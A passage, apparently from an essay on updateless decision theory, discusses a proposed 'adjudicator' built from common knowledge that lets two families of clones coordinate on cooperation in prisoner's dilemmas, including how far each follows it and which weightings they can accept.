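A commenter replied that this leaves open how much knowledge is built into The Algorithm and how much it takes as input. The right answer seems to depend on who is trying to coordinate. The commenter proposed building a new procedure, an *adjudicator*, from the agents' *common knowledge* about each other, meaning each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The adjudicator belongs to neither agent, but both run it and let it influence what they do.

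For the two families, the common knowledge might include only the payoffs, the fact that each family consists of clones, and how far each will follow the adjudicator, without Ann's childhood or Bob's source code. An adjudicator can therefore be far simpler than either person, and both can understand it completely without understanding each other. A familiar idea such as "split unexpected gains equally" could serve as the adjudicator if both people already know it.

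An adjudicator with equal weights for both families would choose cooperation, and everyone would get 3. But each family must still decide whether to follow the adjudicator. The Anns get 5 if they ignore it while the Bobs follow it regardless, and 0 if they follow it and the Bobs don't. So this choice is the original prisoner's dilemma again, unless each family follows the adjudicator only if the other does and can tell whether the other will. The proposal therefore requires common knowledge of how much influence each family will allow.

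The families must also agree on which adjudicator to use. Ann might prefer one that gives each Ann twice the weight of each Bob. It would have the Anns defect and the Bobs cooperate, so Bob would do better by refusing it and getting the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. But the families don't have to agree on exact weights, because any ratio of weights between 2/3 and 3/2 leads to cooperation in the first game. In the random-pairing game, any ratio between 1/15 and 15 leads to cooperation, because defecting against the other family gains little.

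If both families adopt the same adjudicator, they become linked in much the same sense as two runs of one program. The adjudicator chooses one policy, and the twenty people carry it out. Unlike a threat or a promise, this changes the reference class, but only for the decisions they have handed over. The Anns and the Bobs could share an adjudicator for prisoner's dilemmas and still decide everything else separately. But they are still two separate sets when they decide whether to adopt it, so UDT can't settle that decision by treating them as one.
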